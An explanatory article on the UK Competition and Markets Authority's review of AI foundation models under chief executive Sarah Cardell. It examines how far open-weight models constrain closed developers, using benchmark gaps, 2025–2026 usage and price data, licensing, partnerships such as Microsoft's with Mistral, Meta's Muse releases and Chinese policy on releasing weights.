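# Sarah Cardell's CMA on open-source and open-weight AI models as a competitive constraint

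## The CMA's review and what it meant by open models

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer protection authority. In 2023 and 2024 it reviewed the market for foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. Some of these models are free for anyone to download. Others stay on their developers' computers, and customers pay to use them remotely. Among other things, the CMA wanted to know whether the free models keep the sellers of the private ones in check, and it thought that they did to some degree. In the review's last report, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the CMA wrote in a heading that open-source models "remain an important force for competition and innovation".

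Sarah Cardell, a competition lawyer, became the CMA's chief executive on 19 December 2022. According to the CMA's *Chief Executive* page, she previously worked at the law firm Slaughter and May and the energy regulator Ofgem, then spent almost nine years as the CMA's general counsel. The chief executive runs the authority and represents it to ministers, Parliament and the public. Cardell was still in the post in late 2026. The CMA described her as its chief executive when it published *Reimagining competition* (2026), her speech to a conference held by The Economist, and its blog published her *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* (2026) on 26 November.

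Two documents from the foundation model review are in Sarah Cardell's name: the foreword to the launch document, which she signed with Marcus Bokkerink, then the CMA's chair, and a speech in Washington. The CMA as a whole produced the reports, which contain most of the detail on open models.

### Timeline and legal status

The CMA launched the review on 4 May 2023, following a March white paper in which the government asked regulators how they could support AI within their own fields. The launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), set three subjects: competition among the developers of foundation models, the models' effect on other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. It also listed matters the CMA would leave to others, including privacy, copyright, jobs, and most questions of AI alignment (whether AI systems act as people intend). The review therefore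 largely excluded the dispute over whether powerful models are safe to release.

Officials then talked to more than 70 stakeholders, including developers, businesses using the models, consumer organisations and academics. The CMA published its initial report, *AI Foundation Models*, on 18 September 2023. A second round of talks followed, with meetings in Britain and the United States and a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society.

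On 11 April 2024 the CMA published a short update paper. Cardell presented its main points to competition lawyers in Washington the same day, in *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase on AI*. The speech does not mention open-source or open-weight models; Cardell argued more generally for diversity and a "plurality of models". The longer technical update report followed on 16 April. On the review's web page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA has since committed only to watching AI markets and perhaps publishing further updates.

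The CMA became more worried between its two reports. Cardell told her audience in April 2024 that "we were curious" at the start, but that now "we have real concerns" about a handful of very large technology firms. The CMA feared that these firms might withhold computing power and other inputs from rival developers, or use their hold on phones, search and office software to steer customers towards particular models. It had also counted more than 90 partnerships and investments that tied Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or the chip supplier Nvidia to other AI companies, and it worried that such deals would extend the large firms' existing power.

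The CMA was trying to understand a young market early, and it made no finding that any firm had broken the law. In its launch document, it expected modest results: recommendations to government, guidance for businesses, and a decision on whether to look further into particular issues. Anything with legal force would have to come from separate proceedings. Cardell mentioned several, including a market investigation into cloud computing and an examination of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

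The review produced a set of principles, which Cardell urged firms to follow voluntarily. The six that the CMA confirmed in 2024 are access to the inputs needed to build models, diversity of models, choice for customers, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The initial report had proposed seven, with flexibility to switch between models as a separate principle.

The review's informality also limits what it can show about open models. An authority usually begins a competition case by defining the market, which means working out which products customers treat as close substitutes. The CMA stated in a footnote to the initial report that it had not done this and was using the word "market" in its everyday sense. So it never formally tested whether a free, downloadable model and a paid service such as OpenAI's compete for the same customers. It also found no systematic figures on usage,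 users or revenue that would have shown which models led the market. It relied instead on benchmark scores, counts of released models and the opinions of the people it interviewed. This evidence is reasonable for an early survey, but it is weak support for any claim about how strongly one group of products constrains another.

### What a competitive constraint is

A competitive constraint is the pressure that customers' ability to switch puts on a firm's prices, quality and terms. If a firm raises its price and loses enough business to make the increase unprofitable, its rivals constrain it. This can happen even if only some customers are willing to leave, because a firm that cannot tell which ones they are has to keep its offer attractive to all of them. In the launch document, the CMA described the opposite case, in which other businesses come to need foundation models controlled by "a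 few large private companies facing insufficient competitive constraint".

The number of suppliers is a poor guide to the strength of a competitive constraint. In Cardell's account of private dentistry, independent firms run more than 60% of practices, yet prices at the large dental groups rose by an estimated 7% a year between 2023 and 2025. Patients find it hard to compare prices or judge whether they need a treatment, they rarely change dentist, and a practice that is nearly full gains little by charging less. Similarly, hundreds of free AI models might not constrain OpenAI or Google if customers could not tell which were any good, or if switching to one took months of work.

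### Weights, fine-tuning and API access

What switching involves depends on what a customer gets from a developer. Suppose an online furniture shop with twenty employees wants a tool that answers shoppers' questions about deliveries and returns.

A foundation model is a network of calculations that turns an input, such as a customer's question, into an output, such as a reply. Most of the numbers that determine the result are weights, which are multipliers that training adjusts gradually as it works through the data. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has about 70 billion of these adjustable numbers.

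The furniture shop could in theory train a model from scratch, but the expense makes this unrealistic. The first and most expensive stage is pre-training, in which the developer uses hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of text to build up the model's general knowledge. For one of Meta's earlier LLaMA models, this took 2,048 specialised chips and 21 days, according to figures in the CMA's report. Estimates in the same report put the computing cost at about $1.3 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $10 million for Google's PaLM, excluding salaries and failed attempts.

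The shop can start from a model that somebody else has pre-trained and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a small, carefully chosen set of data, perhaps a few thousand of the shop's old emails with customers. The CMA estimated that this takes orders of magnitude less computing power than pre-training, and found that a single graphics chip can be enough. It gave three chatbots from 2023 as examples, all built on weights that Meta had already paid to produce. The makers of Koala, Vicuna and Alpaca spent about $100, $300 and $600 respectively on fine-tuning.

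If the shop chooses a closed model, it will most likely use an API, a connection between its software and a model on someone else's computers. A customer types a question, the shop's website sends it to the developer, and a reply comes back. The shop never holds the weights, and it pays according to how much text the model processes. Some developers will fine-tune a version on the shop's data, but the shop rents that version too and cannot take it to another supplier. Less commonly, a developer lets a customer run a closed model on the customer's own systems, still for a fee.

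With an open model, the shop downloads the weights, fine-tunes them if it wishes and keeps the result. It can keep using that copy, within the terms of the licence, whatever the original developer does next. The download is free, but the shop must pay for the computing power that every reply uses. The CMA noted that this makes the running cost per use higher for foundation models than in some other digital markets. The shop must buy or rent suitable machines and pay for some technical help.

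Many small firms would find that too much trouble. They can also use an open model through an API, because cloud companies run such models on their own machines for customers. For the shop, this can feel just like using a closed model. But several companies can offer the same open model, so a host that raises its price may lose the shop to another, and the shop may not have to change its tool much.

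### Degrees of openness

A developer can keep a model inside the laboratory, release everything needed to rebuild it, or choose something in between. In its technical update, the CMA reprinted a six-level scale of these options, called a gradient of release, that Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, had published in 2023.

| Level | What the developer allows | What the furniture shop could do |
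|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only its own staff can use the model | Nothing |
| Gradual or staged release | A growing circle of users gets access over time | Apply for early access, or wait |
| Hosted access | The public can use the model on the developer's website | Ask it questions by hand |
| Cloud or API access | Customers' software can send requests to the model | Build it into the shop's website and pay per use |
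| Downloadable | Anyone can obtain the weights | Run it, fine-tune it and keep a copy |
| Fully open | The training data and code are public as well | Also study how the developer made it and, with enough money, repeat the training |

"Open-weight" is the precise term for a model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published the rest. The CMA usually wrote "open-source", a term from software, where it means that anyone can read and change the source code. To many programmers it also implies a licence without restrictions on use. The CMA explicitly set that meaning aside in its initial report and acknowledged that people in AI used the term in many different ways.

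The CMA's own use of the term also varied somewhat. The main definition in the initial report covers code, model design and training data, and adds that a release includes the weights "in some cases". In its table of benchmark scores, the CMA labelled models mainly by whether the public could get the weights. Llama 2 therefore counts as open there, although Meta never published the training data and attached conditions to the licence. The later technical update describes the open end of the range as, for example, non-commercial models with weights and "training recipes" available to users. Llama 2 and many other well-known downloadable models would not fit that description.

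The CMA also uses "closed" in more than one sense. In its benchmark table, it labels GPT-4 closed, although any business could use the model through OpenAI's API. In another table of the same report, "closed" means that a model is not released outside the organisation that built it, and models available through an API form a separate group with "limited" access. Using these categories and a list kept by Stanford University, the CMA counted 68 open, 60 closed and 31 limited models in August 2023. If "closed" means "not downloadable", the limited models count as closed too, and open models go from being the largest group to a minority, with 68 against 91.

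The Stanford list was more favourable to open models in 2024. Of more than 120 models released since the first report, the CMA put 52 in the open-source group and 21 in the closed or limited one, leaving over forty in neither. Both counts also weight a student project the same as GPT-4, so they show how common open release had become among developers but very little about what customers used.

The difference between an open-weight model and a fully open one hardly matters to the furniture shop, which needs the weights and a licence that permits commercial use, and has no plans to repeat anyone's training. It matters more to a company that hopes to build a better model than Meta's. That company can adapt the finished model, but the data and methods that would help it make the next one may still be secret. Most of what the CMA called open-source competition gives more choice to businesses that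 use foundation models, and does less for those that want to pre-train their own.

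## How far open models constrain the leading closed developers

Before an open model can hold down OpenAI's prices, a developer has to train it and publish the weights, and other companies have to fine-tune it for particular jobs or run it on their own machines and sell access. Deployers, the businesses that build foundation models into their own products or work, then have an alternative to OpenAI's API. If OpenAI raises its price or worsens its terms, some deployers leave, and OpenAI has to weigh their lost business against the extra revenue from those who stay.

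An open model constrains the leading closed developers only if the model is good enough for the deployer's task and somebody hosts it at a price that leaves a worthwhile saving. The deployer must also be able to switch without spending the whole saving on new tests and rewritten software. Because closed models improve every few months, developers must keep publishing new open ones.

### How many customers have to leave

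In this illustration, whose figures are not the CMA's, a closed developer has 1,000 business customers who each pay £100 a month and cost £40 to serve. Its monthly margin is £60 per customer, or £60,000 in total. If it raises its price by 10%, the margin on each remaining customer rises to £70, so 857 customers bring in about as much as 1,000 did before. The developer therefore loses money on the price rise if more than about 14% of customers leave. This threshold is the price rise divided by the sum of the price rise and the old margin, here 10/(10 + 60).

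The threshold depends heavily on the margin. If serving a customer cost £80 instead of £40, the developer could lose a third of its customers before the increase became unprofitable. For a developer with high margins, losing even a fairly small share of customers can therefore make an increase unprofitable. But high margins can also be a sign that customers rarely leave, so they do not prove that the constraint is strong.

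The constraint also depends on which customers can leave. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 do routine work, such as sorting product reviews, and the other 700 write complicated software and need the best model available. An open model several months behind is a substitute only for the 300. If half of them leave, the developer loses 15% of its sales and the price rise fails. The 700 also avoid the price rise, although none of them would have left.

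This protection disappears if the developer can charge the two groups separately. It can sell a cheap model for routine work and an expensive one for difficult work, then raise only the price of the expensive one. The leading closed developers now sell their models in roughly this way, so open models could put heavy pressure on the prices of their cheapest models but very little on those of their most expensive.

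### The evidence from 2023 and 2024

The CMA drew a similar distinction between customers in its initial report. It said that classifying reviews or writing product descriptions might not require a leading model, and suggested that open models could constrain closed ones even if they never reached the cutting edge. It gave Salesforce's Einstein GPT, which is used to manage customer relationships, as an example of a specialised model that might beat the leaders at one job. Einstein GPT is a commercial product, so the example supports the point about performance but not the point about open models. But the CMA also recognised that a few large developers might dominate if most applications came to need the best performance.

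The CMA's one piece of evidence from inside a closed developer was a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that open models were more cost-effective, easier to customise and less restricted than closed ones. The CMA cited the memo as an indication that open models constrain closed ones, but one engineer's opinion is far from proof that Google changed its prices.

Some stakeholders and press reports described open models as generally smaller and less capable than the best closed models, perhaps because closed developers trained on more data with more powerful hardware. The CMA did not know how much the gap mattered or whether it would last. Fine-tuning seemed to narrow it. In March 2023 the developers of Vicuna-13B, one of the cheap chatbots built on Meta's weights, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The CMA noted doubts about such measures, which are highly subjective and which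 developers tend to choose to suit their own models. Even an accurate 90% would not settle whether a business should switch, because the remaining 10% might make no noticeable difference to the furniture shop but include the questions that matter most to a bank.

By April 2024 open models had improved, but closed ones had too. The Competition and Markets Authority's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) mentions a claim that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French start-up Mistral, rivalled GPT-3.5. Mistral had released it in December 2023, about a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5. GPT-4, which many people still regarded as a leading model, was closed, and so were the newer models whose developers claimed they beat it, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3. Deployers therefore had an open alternative to the closed models of late 2022 but not to the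 leading ones of 2024.

The CMA's counts of open releases are weak evidence of how far open models constrain the leading closed developers. Many open models are variations on one another. Smaug-72B, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-72B, so it adds less choice than a separately trained model would. Fifty models that are too weak for a task put no pressure on the only developer whose model can do it, but one good model offered by several competing hosts might be enough to hold down the price.

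Customers' behaviour is better evidence, and the CMA had some. It heard that businesses might build a prototype on a closed model, which works immediately, and then move to an open one for the finished product. This could save money and protect them if a developer withdrew a model they relied on. But most stakeholders the CMA asked about switching had not changed provider. This is hard to interpret, because few of them had used the technology for long, and a customer who can leave may get good terms by staying. Stakeholders also mentioned obstacles to switching, including exclusive contracts, technical friction and copyright. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had promised to protect their customers against copyright claims, a promise that does not usually come with a model downloaded for free.

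### The capability gap in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index and expresses the gap between open and closed models in months. In October 2025 it found that the best open models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. For the first five months of 2026 it put the gap at four months, or eight points on the index, which it compared to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

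The best open models are now Chinese. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. This is slightly above GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, and well above gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released that same month, which scored 140.8.

On some skills the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its results, includes a September 2026 finding of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and an October finding of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The British government's AI institute had found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

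Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* finds that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A deployer's own work is more like a private test, so the longer lag may be closer to what it would experience.

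A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But Anthropic's new closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

By September the best open model was within three points of the closed leader at 60% of its price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla makes open-source software and advocates for open AI, but it reported that the four highest-scoring models were all closed and that the gap reopens with each round of releases.

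The gap between open and closed models eventually stops mattering for a task of fixed difficulty. Questions about sofa deliveries are no harder than they were in 2023, and the GPT-4 of March that year scores about 126 on Epoch's index, far below today's best open models. A furniture shop can therefore use either kind of model. A company that sells programming tools has to keep up with rivals who use the newest closed model, so it faces a new gap every few months.

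### Prices and usage

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes a study that compared open and closed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many developers and hosts. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open models cost $0.23. The paper puts the price difference at about six times, although these averages imply eight. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance, yet closed models processed roughly 80% of the tokens. The study estimated that moving work to open models could save the world economy about $25 billion a year.

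So in 2025 most customers passed up a large apparent saving, either because switching was harder than it looked or because they highly valued the last 10% of performance.

Usage changed quickly in 2026. The clearest monthly data come from Vercel, an American company whose AI Gateway gives software developers access to many models through one connection. The table combines figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with the August figures from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

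| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The share of tokens then passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), published in October. Vercel's July figures are approximate because they cover only models from four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and value every request at list price.

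One closed developer, Google, clearly lost business. Its share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. In July, most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, mainly in consumer personal assistants. This is the switching the CMA had in mind.

Anthropic, by contrast, received 65% of July's spending for 30% of the tokens. Its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers combined, up from 3.4 times in June. Vercel concluded that price competition was happening "in the part of the market with the least money in it".

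The average price per token on the gateway fell by 13.6% in July, entirely because customers switched to cheaper models. With June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same, so the fall doesn't show that competition was forcing prices down. Customers who stayed with a particular closed model saw little benefit that month.

Closed developers were not necessarily shrinking as open models gained share, because total use of the gateway grew by 59% in July. Vercel's figures imply that use of all models except the four Chinese developers' rose by roughly 40% in tokens and about 30% in spending. Much of the work that went to open models may have been new work that nobody would have paid a closed developer to do.

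There were some signs that open models were also putting pressure on closed developers at the more expensive end of the market. GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, both released in the summer of 2026, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, yet customers used them heavily. Vercel considered them the first open models to take on a meaningful share of the work that closed developers had traditionally held. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* for the business outlet Yicai, reported that by November the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had 10.1% of spending on coding through OpenRouter, second to Claude Opus 5.5 with 22%.

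Customers of both marketplaces are mostly programmers, who find switching unusually easy. Larger companies seem to have started later but moved in the same direction. Databricks, a software company that handles AI traffic for thousands of them, found that open models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

Each of these services covers only part of the market. Liu warned that OpenRouter misses customers who deal directly with a developer, use a cloud company or run a model themselves. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in a week in November, an average of 30 trillion a day. Fireworks, which hosts open models, says that its customers' fine-tuned models alone process more than 40 trillion a day. Lambert (2026) cites the Fireworks figure in *How big is the open model economy today?* and calls the available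 measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise". The figure does at least show that companies are fine-tuning and hosting open models on a large scale.

### Switching and the threat of switching

Market shares can also understate the constraint. A closed developer may keep its prices low because customers could leave, and so few do. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this argument, citing industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored the prices of Chinese APIs since early 2025, even for customers who never used it. This is plausible but hard to confirm without knowing what prices would otherwise have been. Anthropic's widening premium suggests that the threat of customers leaving has so far been much weaker at the top of the market.

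Customers do not seem to choose models mainly on price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. If a closed developer lost as little use after a 10% price rise, the loss would be far below the 14% in the example above. But the study compared prices across different models, not price changes for the same model. More expensive models are usually better, so the study probably understates how sensitive customers are to price.

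The case of Claude Fable 5 comes closer to showing how individual customers behave. Its share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, and nine in ten teams using it cut back. They most often moved to Claude Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token. These customers were willing to switch to save money, but much of their spending stayed with Anthropic. Competition from open models may have been one reason Anthropic offered a cheaper option, although Kitson's figures cannot show this.

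How hard it is to leave a provider depends on what the customer has built. On Vercel's gateway, changing models takes one line of code. Elsewhere, a customer may have months of stored conversations and settings that do not transfer easily. Companies whose AI systems carry out long tasks can also build up working data with one provider, so leaving may become harder even while prices fall. An open model makes it easier to change hosts, but moving to a different model still takes work, since instructions and tests that suit Claude may not suit Kimi.

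*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses spending data from the American payments company Ramp and finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. A developer could lose 14% of its sales if a few of these customers left, and they can afford engineers to manage the change. But if these large customers need the best model, the closed developers would lose little revenue even if thousands of small businesses, such as furniture shops, moved to DeepSeek.

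Fast switching also shortens the useful life of an open model. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights, their customers could keep the copies they had. The furniture shop might be content with its copy for years, but customers with more demanding work would soon want something better. Any pressure on the more expensive closed models therefore depends on a few companies continuing to give away models that are very expensive to make.

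## How large firms can control open releases

The companies that pay for the most capable open models can stop publishing them at any time. The CMA's initial report described a scenario in which developers lose ready access to computing power, data or other inputs, leaving only a handful of firms able to make and maintain the leading models. Those firms' strong position could then give them both the ability and the incentive to offer the models only in closed form, at unfair prices and on unfair terms. Open models would gradually disappear because no firm that could afford to make a good one would have a reason to publish it, even if open models could match closed ones on quality.

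In 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority said that many of the most capable open models came from some of the best-funded developers, which had more computing power and skilled staff. Its examples were Llama and Gemma, from the large technology firms Meta and Google, and the first model from Mistral, a smaller company with rich investors. The open ecosystem might therefore still depend on these well-funded developers.

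Developers can fine-tune open models cheaply, but they still depend on the large firms that release them, because thousands of fine-tuned models can be built from a few sets of pre-trained weights. If Meta had stopped releasing open models after Llama 2, other developers could have kept adapting it, but they would have been improving an ageing model.

### Means of control

A large firm cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, but it can restrict what they do with their copies, make the copies harder to run, or withhold its next model.

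| Means of control | Weights already released | Future models |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping releases | Existing copies keep working | Users get no newer weights |
| Restrictive licence | Users keep their copies but must obey the terms | The developer can set stricter terms each time |
| Control of a marketplace | Customers may lose hosted access there, but other hosts can offer the model | New models may struggle to reach customers |
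| Control of computing power | Copies may cost more to run | Rivals may be unable to train a competitive model |
| Partnership with a developer | No direct effect | The partner may press the developer to keep models closed |

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, called the practice of stopping releases "open first, closed later" in a June 2023 blog post that the CMA quoted. A firm uses openness to attract business and gathers a steady stream of data. Once it has grown large, it closes its system so that customers cannot easily leave and competitors cannot easily enter.

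This pattern only partly fits downloadable weights. A furniture shop that runs Llama 2 on its own machine sends Meta no data, and it keeps its copy if Meta stops releasing its models openly. The tactic mainly pressures customers who need the next version.

Developers may also stop because they run out of money. One prominent contributor of open models told the CMA in 2023 that it would give up developing foundation models after releasing several small ones. The CMA was unsure whether investors would keep funding models that anyone could download, unless the developers had something else to sell, such as software that made the models easier to use.

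A licence can limit competition even when a model's weights are public. Meta allowed only research use of its original LLaMA model, so businesses could not lawfully build products on the weights behind Koala, Vicuna and Alpaca, chatbots made cheaply in early 2023. Llama 2 permitted commercial use, but its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a small group that included some of Meta's main competitors. The licence also restricted everyone else's use of Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models.

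Other licences affect much smaller businesses. By 2024 Stability AI, a developer best known for image models, charged for commercial use through a membership scheme. Its middle tier was for customers with less than $1 million in annual revenue, a limit that a shop with twenty employees could easily exceed. Customers above that limit had to take the enterprise tier.

Marketplaces give large firms influence over models they did not make. Amazon's Bedrock offers customers Amazon's own models alongside open and closed ones from other developers, including Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. Microsoft and Google run similar services. In 2024 the CMA thought that these services gave deployers a useful range of models, but that the firms running them might later use them to control which models reached customers.

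In *The UK CMA's AI Foundation Models Initial Report* (2023), the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright saw Amazon's Bedrock as evidence of broad access and argued that developers have strong reasons to want many businesses to use their models. The firm's case is particularly strong for open models. If Amazon removed a popular one, another host could offer the same weights without a new deal with the developer. But a business that buys all its computing from Amazon might still choose another model on Bedrock to avoid adding a supplier.

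Control of computing power is more serious because it affects who can make a leading model at all. In 2024 only a handful of firms could rely on their own computers to make one. The CMA cited media reports of waits of up to a year for Nvidia's H100 chips, and it feared that firms with plenty of computing power might restrict rivals' access. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) objected that the CMA had not shown that any cloud company had refused to supply a developer, or was likely to. That is a fair criticism of the evidence for deliberate exclusion, but a shortage can leave a small developer unable to compete even if every supplier treats it fairly.

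Partnerships could let a large firm influence a developer without buying it. Microsoft, for instance, might supply money, computers and customers to a start-up that could not easily replace them, and the start-up might then avoid publishing models that competed with Microsoft's products. The CMA's count of over 90 partnerships is a poor measure of this influence because it includes any relationship that one of the firms publicly called a partnership or collaboration. Most did not involve a stake of 50% or more, and some were little more than agreements to list a model on a marketplace. The CMA also found that several of the six large firms had often backed the same company, which may give the company alternatives but also extends the large firms' reach.

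### Mistral's paid models and its deal with Microsoft

Mistral was one of the CMA's main examples of a developer becoming less open. Founded in April 2023, it raised $113 million four weeks later and about $415 million more that December. It published the weights of its first models, including Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. In early 2024 it released its newest models, Small, Medium and Large, under paid commercial licences.

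Mistral released Mistral Large on 26 February 2024, the same day Microsoft announced a partnership with the company. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Mistral agreed to use Microsoft's Azure cloud and to offer its leading commercial models there. Microsoft invested €15 million in convertible bonds, which would become shares at Mistral's next funding round. They also left open the possibility of joint research.

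The CMA asked for comments on the deal in April and decided on 17 May that it had no power to review it as a merger. For the deal to qualify, Microsoft would have needed at least "material influence" over Mistral, meaning the ability to affect how Mistral managed its business and what strategy it followed. This is the lowest level of control that merger law covers. The CMA did not believe that Microsoft had it, for several reasons:

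- Microsoft's bonds would become less than 1% of Mistral's shares, with no seat on the board and no special veto.
- Azure supplied a fairly modest part of the computing power that Mistral had under contract.
- Mistral could sell its models elsewhere, and already did so through Bedrock, the data company Snowflake and its own website.

The CMA said that a computing or distribution deal could, in other circumstances, give a large firm material influence over a developer. It would look for exclusivity or terms that restricted how the developer made money from its intellectual property. A clause that prevented the developer from publishing weights might well count. The CMA identified no such terms in Mistral's agreement.

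The decision makes it unlikely that Microsoft forced Mistral to start charging, but it does not explain why Mistral did so. The more obvious explanation is that Mistral, a young company with expensive computers and investors to repay, needed revenue. If so, a start-up's own finances may be enough to make it less open, even if no large firm controls it.

Other partnerships also fell outside the merger rules. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft's much larger deal with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA applied the Mistral approach to Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The CMA found that Google lacked material influence, largely because Anthropic could buy computing power and sell its models elsewhere. These decisions are evidence that partnerships do not routinely give large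 firms control, but the CMA did not assess how the deals affected competition.

### Warnings without forecasts

The uncertainties the CMA identified included whether developers would need ever larger models or private data, and whether open models would keep their funding and stay competitive. Norton Rose Fulbright's broadest criticism in 2023 was that the CMA had provided "no evidence that any of these uncertainties are likely to happen".

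The CMA had already conceded much of this in a footnote. It called its possible futures "necessarily stylised outcomes" and did not claim that any of them would happen "in the way we describe or at all". It had extended trends it thought might emerge, to see how they would affect competition.

The law firm was right that the report did not show a closed market to be likely. But a regulator can reasonably look for early signs of a problem before it can estimate how likely the problem is, as long as nobody later treats its scenario as a prediction. The CMA also had a little evidence about open models, from the contributor that planned to stop and from Meta's restrictive licences. Mistral's paid models strengthened the case in 2024, although one start-up's decision was very different from a few dominant firms closing off the market.

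### Meta's change of course

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, after years of publishing the weights of its Llama models. Muse Spark powered Meta's AI assistant, and Meta offered outside access only to selected partners, through an API in "private preview". Fortune (2026) noted that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Muse family would later include new open models, according to *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*.

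Meta changed direction again in August. It announced a new focus on open-weight models and released one called Muse Glimmer, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model, within a few weeks. In an essay, Zuckerberg tried to distinguish Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both lobbied the American government for help competing with Chinese open models.

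The CMA was therefore right that open supply could depend on the plans of one rich company. But the CMA had imagined in 2023 that this company would be dominant, and Meta closed Muse Spark from a weaker position. Ars Technica described its AI strategy as "struggling". A firm that trails the leaders may want to sell access to an expensive new model, or it may decide to attract users by giving the model away. Meta tried both within four months. This is somewhat reassuring for competition, because a company that stops publishing weights can start again, but less so for a business that must choose now whose models to build on.

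### The shift to Chinese suppliers

When Meta closed Muse Spark, deployers could still turn to the Chinese developers that now make the best open models. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Other developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, and Singapore's national AI programme has also used Qwen.

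Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish weights. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its leading model closed in 2024 but reconsidered after its rival DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a Z.ai director, said a company could become famous through open models and then earn money from its API: "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". He added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API unless the company was open. Li's plan resembles the start of "open first, closed later", although Z.ai can make money by selling access while the weights remain public.

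Some large Chinese firms already keep models closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not publish its Doubao models. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to release weights in full while its managers cared more about revenue from the API. The CMA's worry about well-funded firms applies to Alibaba almost as well as to Meta.

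Beijing supports open models for its own reasons. China has much less computing power than the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much. Published weights let programmers around the world improve Chinese models, and they help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to run them. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can also use the models offline, without relying on a foreign company that might cut them off.

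Those advantages do not guarantee that Beijing will allow every release. Cheung and Wang describe growing support for a tiered system, with stricter controls on more sensitive models. Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed one version in May at a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court. Under his plan, developers of basic open technology would file details with a regulator. The most advanced open technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would generally not publish technology that affected national security. This was still a proposal in August, but the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

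At those meetings officials also raised the idea of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to list models that developers may not publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Such rules would limit future releases but would not remove weights that are already public.

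A Chinese company banned from publishing a powerful model's weights might still sell foreigners access to the model through an API. Limits that applied only to weights would therefore give developers another reason to choose closed models.

American policy also threatens this supply. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and Chinese chips are only a partial substitute. Liang said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and that Chinese production capacity is limited. If the United States tightened its rules, developers such as Moonshot might need longer to train each new model.

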